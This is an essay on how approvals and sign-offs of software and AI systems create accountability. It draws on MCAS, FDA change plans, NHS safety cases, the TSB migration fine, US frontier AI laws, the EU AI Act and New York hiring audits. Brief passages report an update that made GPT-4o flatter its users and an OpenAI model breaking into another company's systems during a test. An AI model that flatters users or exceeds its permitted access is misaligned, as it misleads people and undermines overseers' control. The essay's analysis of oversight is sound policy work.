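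Accurate documents would not by themselves have made MCAS safe. The FAA's (2022) summary of the aircraft's return to service listed MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser as safety issues. All three were design faults. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. That version would probably have coped with one bad sensor even if it had been poorly documented.

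Pilots who had never read about MCAS were less likely to recognise what their plane was doing. Because documents were missing, reviewers also had fewer chances to find the faults. The review team believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

That is plausible, but some people at Boeing knew the details and still accepted the design. In December 2015 an engineer who also worked on the FAA's behalf asked whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated activations, another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think it was, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Those at a meeting two days later decided against a redesign. FAA engineers might have been harder to satisfy because they weren't selling the aircraft,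 but a correct document would only have given them the chance to object.

MCAS was conventional software with fixed rules, so its engineers could state its limit as a single number. A machine-learning model's behaviour rarely has such a limit, but its authority often does, such as the largest loan it may approve without a person. If the lender raises that amount from $5,000 to $20,000, the model may be as accurate as before, but a mistake may cost far more. The lender should then reassess how much harm a wrong decision could do, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

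### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Manufacturers generally have to submit a new application for each significant change, which is impractical for a model that developers want to retrain every few months. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), an application can include a plan for future changes. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they may have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, though other modifications can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

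Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans of adults. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on scans from more hospitals. Before each release, the company must test the new version on 3,000 scans that it never uses for training, 1,000 with bleeding and 2,000 without. The new version must find at least 92% of the bleeds and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of the scans without bleeding.

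The company retrains the model with scans from six more hospitals. The new version finds 940 of the 1,000 bleeds (94%) and wrongly flags 160 of the 2,000 healthy scans (8%). The plan allows this change, so the company can release the new version.

The company then wants to sell the same software for use on children. This is outside the plan, even if the engineers change no code and the software finds 97% of bleeds in a test on children's scans, because the FDA reviewed a product for adults, and children's brains and injuries differ from adults'. A retrained version for adults that found only 91% of bleeds would also be outside the plan. The company could not bring that version within the plan by lowering the minimum to 90%, because that would change the plan itself, whereas frontier AI labs can rewrite their own thresholds.

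A plan like this needs a limit on repeated attempts. A version that would find 91% of bleeds in the long run has about a 15% chance of scoring at least 92% on 1,000 scans by luck. If the company trained ten such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is:

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

The plan could require the company to report every attempt, or to use fresh scans after a failure.

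The lender could use the same approach without a regulator. It could approve quarterly retraining in advance, as long as predicted and actual default rates stay within one percentage point of each other for every group it lends to. The approver would then review the limits carefully once, which is probably better than glancing at each new version. The plan's main weakness is that it covers only changes that somebody foresaw. Even an excellent plan for adjusting MCAS at high speed would not have helped Boeing when it needed the software at low speed.

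### England's clinical safety officers

England requires safety documents from both the manufacturers of health software, under a standard called DCB0129, and the hospitals and other organisations that deploy it, under DCB0160. Under both standards, a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, has to assess how the software could harm patients. This assessment results in a safety case, much like those that Google DeepMind staff write. The manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital needs its own because the risks also depend on how its staff use the software. Both standards also cover risks from later changes to the product.

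Many digital systems in the National Health Service (NHS) lack these documents, although the law requires them. In early 2025, Oskrochi used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations about their systems and safety documents. Of these, 178 reported how many digital systems they used, 14,747 deployments in all. Where information on safety documents was available, 17.3% of deployments had both, 13.3% had one and 70.1% had neither. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because some organisations answered only some of the questions.) In the median organisation, about a quarter of deployments had both documents, and only 13 organisations had both for every system they used.

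In Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of clinical safety officers, called the findings "alarming" but not surprising. The article also repeats Oskrochi's estimate that more than 10,000 deployments had no documents. The percentage is more reliable than this total, because the organisations that reported how many of their deployments were fully documented had only 9,292 deployments between them. Organisations may also have counted deployments differently. One hospital trust reported 1,115 and others reported three, and official descriptions of which systems the standards cover are inconsistent.

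The figures cover all kinds of digital health systems, most of which are probably not machine learning. They also show only whether a document exists. Some undocumented systems may be safe, and some documents may describe a version that the hospital has since replaced. A 2026 follow-up study examined the causes of the low compliance but, according to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS*, left out primary care and adult social care, so compliance there is still unknown.

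One likely cause is that no central body monitors compliance or requires organisations to report it. Ontario's experience with surgical checklists suggests that mandatory reporting would probably produce more safety cases, but not necessarily safer care. To find out whether the documents were any good, someone would have to pick a few systems at random and compare each safety case with the software staff actually use.

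### When to renew a sign-off

A sign-off should list what it depends on: the model version, the prompt and settings, the data sources, the users, what the system can do, and the main assumptions. Without this list, nobody can tell whether a change matters. The following re-approval triggers would suit most machine-learning models.

| Renew the sign-off when | Example at the lender | Failure it is meant to prevent |
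|---|---|---|
| The system gets more power | The model may approve larger loans without a person | Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser four times as far, without updating key documents |
| It gets new users or a new purpose | Students can apply | Boeing built MCAS for high-speed turns and reused it near low-speed stalls |
| Someone retrains it or edits a prompt or setting outside an approved plan | The cut-off changes from 5% to 3% | An update made GPT-4o flatter its users |
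| A supplier or data source changes | A credit bureau redefines debt | A mismatch in medical codes gave patients the wrong QRISK2 scores |
| Evidence contradicts an assumption | Many students miss their first payment | A test pilot took over ten seconds where Boeing assumed four |
| The facts behind a related approval change | Lawyers approved refusal letters for an older version | An FAA official let Boeing cut MCAS from the manual without knowing of the redesign |
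| Small changes have accumulated | A year or ten minor updates have passed since the last full review | The FAA's rule did not adequately cover the combined effects of changes to the 737 |
| Another organisation starts using it | A sister bank adopts the model | Most NHS deployments in the survey had no safety case for local use |

Software can detect some of these changes. It can record a digital fingerprint of the model file, prompt and settings at sign-off, and later block any version that does not match. The fingerprint would not change if the company started advertising to students, so product staff would have to report new users and purposes. Checking whether the assumptions still hold requires regular monitoring of results, as banks do with their models.

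Renewal can be limited to the parts of the review that a change affects. If the lender changes only the cut-off, the engineers can rerun the tests at 3% and the ethics staff can check the error rates again, while the lawyers' approval of the training data still stands. A team that faces a month of meetings over every edit will be tempted to call all its edits minor. Someone outside the development team should therefore decide whether a change is minor, based on the change itself as well as the engineers' description of it.

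## What the signed record does after a failure

Outsiders most want to see a sign-off after a failure, when they need to know who approved what. One of the best-documented cases is the failed move to new computer systems at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. The case did not involve machine learning, but the bank had a release decision, a very long file and a signed statement, and a regulator later compared the statement with the evidence behind it.

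TSB had been renting its systems from Lloyds, its former parent. Sabadell, the Spanish bank that now owned TSB, wanted to move it to a platform that its subsidiary SABIS would build and run. TSB made the switch over the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. The customers' data arrived intact, but online, mobile, telephone and branch banking all had serious faults. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to get back to normal.

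### From unfinished tests to a confident paragraph

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, describes how the bank approved the move. The authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks.

TSB's procedure looked thorough. The head of each business function had to answer a grid of questions, store the supporting evidence in a virtual data room and sign an attestation that the function was ready. The attestations were identical except for Abarca's, which had an extra paragraph about SABIS.

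SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers and considered four of them critical. On April 4 it asked those four to confirm that they were ready. Three had replied by the next day, when SABIS wrote to Abarca. A few tests were still unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. All but one of the confirmations, including SABIS's own, came with caveats about outstanding tasks or tests. The fourth supplier replied on April 10, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds.

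On April 17 Abarca attested that SABIS was prepared. He wrote that SABIS had confirmed it would finish the necessary work in time, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not attach the letter or ask SABIS for a newer one. The letter was in the data room but not in the board's papers. The next day the board received a 972-page memo containing the attestations and a recommendation to go ahead.

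The doubts dropped out in stages on the way to the board. The suppliers told SABIS what they still had to do, SABIS told Abarca that it expected no trouble, and Abarca told the board that SABIS was ready. A director could have read all 972 pages without learning that the assurance was based on forecasts.

It is less clear that the letter would have changed the board's mind. SABIS finished the outstanding tests on April 17, so a director who asked about them the next day might have received a reassuring answer. It would have been better to ask what the tests covered, because Slaughter and May, the law firm that investigated for TSB's board, reported in 2019 that SABIS had tested the platform's performance in only one of its two data centres. Abarca could have found this out by asking for the test results instead of a statement about them.

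### What the regulator fined Abarca for

The authority calculated the fine from Abarca's income of about £777,000 in the year before the failure. It took 15% of that, or £116,600, and deducted 30% because he agreed to settle:

£116,600 × 0.7 = £81,620

According to the Bank of England, two regulators together fined TSB itself £48.65 million, about 600 times as much, and TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

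The authority fined Abarca for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB followed the rules on outsourcing, not for signing a false statement. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. He would have had the same duty even if he had never written the extra paragraph, and the breach began in March 2016, two years before he signed the attestation. Some services, such as the mobile app and cash machines, moved to the new platform early and ran into problems, but he did not have TSB formally reassess SABIS afterwards. He also relied on the suppliers' confirmations without checking whether SABIS had examined them critically.

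Since 2016 the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks to assign responsibilities to named senior managers, and an earlier TSB document had made Abarca answerable for the relationship with SABIS. The attestation recorded exactly what he had told the board and on what date, so the authority could compare it with the letter in the data room and see what he had left out.

This was valuable because several committees, a risk department, internal auditors and outside consultants all took part in the programme. The consultants alone wrote more than 40 reports. If TSB had not named one person as responsible for SABIS, each group could plausibly have blamed another. Even so, the fine came five years after the failure.

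### Ten years of named responsibility

The law firm Linklaters called Abarca's case the first against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules specific to that role. Few cases have followed, and in the next one the Bank of England announced a £118,808 fine for Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank. An article on JD Supra (2024) described Hunter's case as only the third successful one under either the general or the senior manager conduct rules, and the second about reasonable steps. A&O Shearman's *PRA fines former notified non-executive director of Wyelands Bank* (2025) reports a further £72,000 fine for a lack of due skill, care and diligence.

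Other recent cases involve concealment. *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes a trend of action against senior managers who kept important information from regulators. Such cases give an honest manager little guidance on how much checking is enough before signing.

The small number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators seldom act. Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) notes that the regulators see the regime as more successful at deterring misconduct than at producing fines, though they have an interest in believing this. But *Rumblings over UK review of ‘bad apples’ regime* mentions 53 investigations by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's other main financial regulator, when only one person had faced enforcement action. Being investigated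 can be frightening and expensive even if no fine follows, so the number of fines understates the pressure on managers.

The UK is now reducing the paperwork while keeping named people responsible. Firms have to certify each year that staff below senior manager level who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Several respondents to a consultation said the certificate had become a formality, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). On October 22, 2026, regulators proposed abolishing it for about 139,000 people, and the FCA estimates that this would help cut firms' annual compliance costs by £229.9 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms would still have to check that these employees were suitable.

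Under the same proposals, some firms could appoint certain senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that unsuitable people could be appointed. The FCA also acknowledges that it may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. But the managers would have the same duties, including the one Abarca breached. The regulators plan to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them in later that year, if Parliament passes the necessary law.

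This is a sensible division. A regulator learns very little from a certificate that an employer issues to thousands of people every year, almost always with the same result, but can use a record of who is responsible for a supplier to identify whom to question. A UK bank that used the lender's credit model could benefit from the same division by naming one executive as responsible for the model and requiring fewer identical attestations from everyone else.

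### What US states can demand

No US state has given AI executives a duty like Abarca's. California, New York and Illinois instead require developers of the most powerful models to disclose certain information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because they all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's SB 53 came first. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains its logic. Legislating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. The approach and the name "trust but verify" come from *The California Report on Frontier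 AI Policy* (2025). Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives incident reports.

The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe the two laws that followed. The main requirements for the largest developers are:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
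|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Must publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Safety framework | Safety framework |
| Must report | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety incidents |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

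None of these laws gives the public the internal approval file. California's SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets and security, as long as it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. After a serious accident, the state's attorney general could compare the two versions. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law's publication and reporting rules, and the maximum is $1 million per violation.

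The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its own framework. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Illinois's audits will partly address this problem, but a company with a weak framework could still pass if auditors only check that it did what it promised.

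A duty to follow one's own framework may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for 30 days, another promises "appropriate testing", and both stop after 20 days. A state could easily prove that the first company broke its promise but would struggle to prove that the second did, so lawyers at both companies have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. This is a conjecture, since nobody appears to have measured whether frameworks became vaguer after SB 53 took effect. Singer and colleagues want California to settle early how much detail to require, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

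Incident reporting has a different weakness because companies can report only what they notice. After an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during a test in the summer of 2026, other developers looked for similar incidents and quickly found some. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed them. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped if it began only when a company learned of the incident.

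Governor Gavin Newsom of California recently signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that would go much further. The state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing throughout development and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The history of SB 53 suggests that these proposals may change. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened that law and that legislators had given up provisions on safety and liability.

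None of the three laws covers the lender's credit model. US law does require lenders to give a rejected applicant the main reasons for the refusal, so the student would learn, for example, that a short borrowing history had counted against the application. But the student would not learn that the engineers had tested the model on only 120 student loans.

### The EU's signed declaration

The credit model would get much closer attention in the European Union, because the AI Act treats systems that judge whether individuals are creditworthy as high-risk, along with many systems used in hiring, education and policing.

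The developer must prepare technical documentation before it sells or uses such a system. This must describe the system's purpose, design, training data, performance and limitations, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The developer then checks that the system meets the Act's requirements and signs an EU declaration of conformity stating the signer's name and position. The developer must keep both documents for ten years and give them to the authorities on a reasoned request.

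For credit scoring, the developer does this check itself. No outside body has to approve the result, so the declaration is an attestation by the party that wants to release the system. It still has legal force, because by making it the developer takes responsibility for the system's compliance. Most breaches of a developer's duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (Small companies face the lower of the two.)

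The Act makes the company responsible, whereas the UK regime also makes the manager personally responsible. If the lender's compliance director signed a careless declaration, regulators could fine the lender, but the Act itself does not give the director a personal duty to take reasonable steps, like the one Abarca breached. Investigators would use the signature mainly to decide whom to interview first.

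These rules do not yet apply to the credit model. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of new general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

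The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. Experience with an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives some indication of how informative these explanations may be. That law requires online platforms to state their reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform, and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the first round of grading, which Brandes then checked. But the result suggests that a company can fill in every required field without helping the affected person understand the decision.

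### The missing audits in New York City

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. They must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these documents as a job applicant would. They checked 391 employers:

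| What the students looked for | Employers that had posted it | Share of 391 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit report | 18 | 4.6% |
| Notice to applicants | 13 | 3.3% |

The rule applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without an audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Someone looking at the website cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 95% figure is therefore not the share of employers that broke the law.

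Nearly all the audits that employers did post had impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. US officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it, instead of posting the audit. The study cannot separate these explanations.

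Defenders of audits can reply that the law failed because the city barely enforced it. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, supports them. The city agency in charge relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. A job applicant is unlikely to complain about software that the employer never mentioned. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

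Weak enforcement explains a large part of this, but the design of the law made enforcement harder. An inspector who sees no audit on a website must first find out whether the employer needed one. The city could fix this by requiring every large employer to file a short signed statement each year saying whether it uses hiring software, what the software does, and why the law does or doesn't apply. This would add paperwork, but a false statement is much easier to investigate than a missing one. An inspector could choose 50 statements at random and compare them with the software in use.

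The problem goes beyond New York. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) say that audits of AI systems are meant to hold organisations accountable but rarely do. They propose that outsiders examine both how a team builds a system and what it produces, throughout development. They tried this on two systems, a tool for tagging business documents and one for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts about the method. The trials revealed problems specific to each system but were too small and too short to show whether assurance makes systems safer.

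### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies respond to vague laws. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to prevent it. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, special offices and complaint procedures. Some of these reduced discrimination, but others left hiring, pay and promotion much as they were. The latter are examples of symbolic compliance, in which a company produces the documents and offices a law calls for without changing the conduct the law was meant to change.

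Edelman's more troubling claim is that when employees sued, courts increasingly treated the existence of a policy or complaint procedure as evidence that the employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether it worked. Edelman and colleagues found this trend in a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. If they are right, companies gradually define what counts as obeying the law, and courts adopt their definition.

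The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied this theory to privacy. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021) describe technology companies with privacy officers, training courses and impact assessments whose products still collect as much data as before. Some engineers treated the assessment as a form to get past. Waldman's interviews and observation can show how an assessment loses its purpose, but not how often this happens. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more optimistic in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed privacy officers and found that some had real influence over products, particularly when the law was open-ended and the company feared for its reputation. They had chosen officers whom others considered leaders in the field, so the officers' companies were probably better than average.

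Research on diversity at work offers better measurements. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 US workplaces over about three decades. Diversity training and bias feedback for managers were among the least effective ways to increase the share of women and Black people in management. The broadest increases followed when workplaces made particular people responsible, such as a task force or a full-time member of staff. Training also seemed to work better in those workplaces. The companies chose their own programmes, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Still, the study suggests that making someone responsible for a result does more than requiring everyone to complete an exercise.

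Edelman's theory is also a reply to people who blame weak enforcement, because it implies that more enforcement would help only if inspectors tested the software or questioned the people who approved it. If New York City hired 100 inspectors just to check that employers had posted their audits, compliance would rise sharply, as reported use of the surgical checklist did in Ontario, but hiring might not change.

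Apart from Abarca's extra paragraph, the executives in TSB's file had all signed the same text, a warning sign that an inspector could have looked for. People who have looked into different parts of a large project usually have different worries. The executives may all have checked carefully and reached the same conclusion, but identical wording makes it impossible to tell who had looked.

### Internal documents in lawsuits

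In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other, a procedure called discovery. Approval records, emails and chat messages may then become public. A company can often choose who reviews its models, but it has no say over the plaintiffs' lawyers, who read these records far more closely than most approvers did.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta for training its language models on their books. Documents unsealed in early 2025 included an internal memo about LibGen, an online library of pirated books. It recorded that Meta's AI team had received approval to use LibGen, subject to agreed precautions, after the question had gone up to "MZ", evidently the chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. The memo showed how high up this conditional sign-off went, which is often hard to establish, but it did not decide the case. In June 2025 the judge ruled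 that training on the books was fair use, largely because these authors had not presented enough evidence that it harmed the market for their work.

New Mexico's attorney general obtained a different kind of record in a suit accusing Meta of failing to protect children. Reuters reported in January 2026 that court filings included internal messages about the company's AI chatbots. Safety staff had objected to romantic role play involving minors. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for parental controls to switch the chatbots off, but AI managers had refused, attributing the decision to Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a false impression. The messages are evidence of what employees wrote at the time, but a court would have to decide whether they described Zuckerberg's decision correctly.

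The list of departments that approved Meta's chatbot rules showed no disagreement, but these informal messages about the same products contained a lot of it. If a company records only the final approval, outsiders may later have to reconstruct the argument from whatever chat messages survive.

Plaintiffs have to rely on public material until they get internal documents. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o to beat a competitor, a claim newspapers had reported the year before. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. Published policies and system cards can also become evidence, since a plaintiff can compare what the company promised with what the product did.

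A dated record also limits the excuses a company can make later. US courts judge a government agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, and Brandes explains that they distrust reasons it adds afterwards. Companies face no such rule, so if the lender kept no record, its lawyers could argue at trial that the head of consumer lending had weighed the risk to students and accepted it. That argument would be harder to make if the lender had a signed approval form that mentioned only the launch date.

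### Whether fear of disclosure makes people write less

Some staff do write less when they expect lawyers to read their notes. The best evidence comes from outside AI. In 2014 General Motors hired the former federal prosecutor Anton Valukas to investigate why it had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which was later linked to 124 deaths. Some employees told him they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. He could not find a lawyer who had given that instruction. GM had also trained staff to avoid words such as "defect" in written reports.

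In the US government's case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 of "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". Google had by default deleted employees' chat messages after a day, and taught staff to add a lawyer to sensitive emails and mark them as privileged. US law generally protects confidential messages sent to get legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and copying in a lawyer isn't enough to make an ordinary business email privileged. Mehta criticised these practices but did not punish Google for them.

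There is also some evidence about research into product harms. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold certain messages about its studies of teenagers. According to the ruling, Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings that could create legal liability. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said the discussions were routine and nobody had deleted any findings. The judge was deciding what evidence the District of Columbia could use in its lawsuit, not whether Meta had harmed anyone.

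Most of the argument is still conjecture for sign-offs of machine-learning models. The survey by Chappidi and colleagues found reports of altered records, but no published study seems to have tested whether reviewers of AI models write differently when they expect disclosure. A company could test this by giving its reviewers the same faulty model and telling only half of them that a court may read their notes.

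Lawyers have a reasonable case for caution. Suppose a reviewer at the lender lists twenty concerns about the credit model. The team investigates them all and correctly finds nineteen harmless, but wrongly dismisses the twentieth. If that one leads to harm, a plaintiff will present it to the jury as a warning the lender ignored, and the nineteen correct judgements will look irrelevant. A company that asks its reviewers to be frank takes on a legal risk that a less careful competitor avoids.

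But secrecy has drawbacks for the company too. If lawyers run the review and restrict who can read it, the engineers who build the next version may never learn what went wrong with the last one. The company may also have to waive privilege to use the review in its own defence. If Abarca had asked SABIS hard questions and recorded the answers, that record would have been his best evidence that he had taken reasonable steps.

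The lender can reduce the danger without telling anyone to write less. It can record who looked into each serious concern, what they found and why they accepted or rejected it. If hundreds of students default, an earlier warning about them looks much less damaging when the record also shows a decision to send all students' applications to staff. A sensible reason for rejecting a concern at least shows that somebody considered it. These records won't, and shouldn't, protect a lender that understood the risk and launched anyway.

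Legislators could go further and protect some candid safety reviews from use in court. A 2005 US law already does this in medicine. Hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to specialised safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain them. Plaintiffs can still get the patient's medical records, so the facts remain available. A similar rule for AI could protect reviewers' speculation about what might go wrong while leaving test results, approvals and the reasons for them open to courts. Companies would be tempted to label everything as protected speculation, so the law would have to specify which records they must keep outside the protected file.
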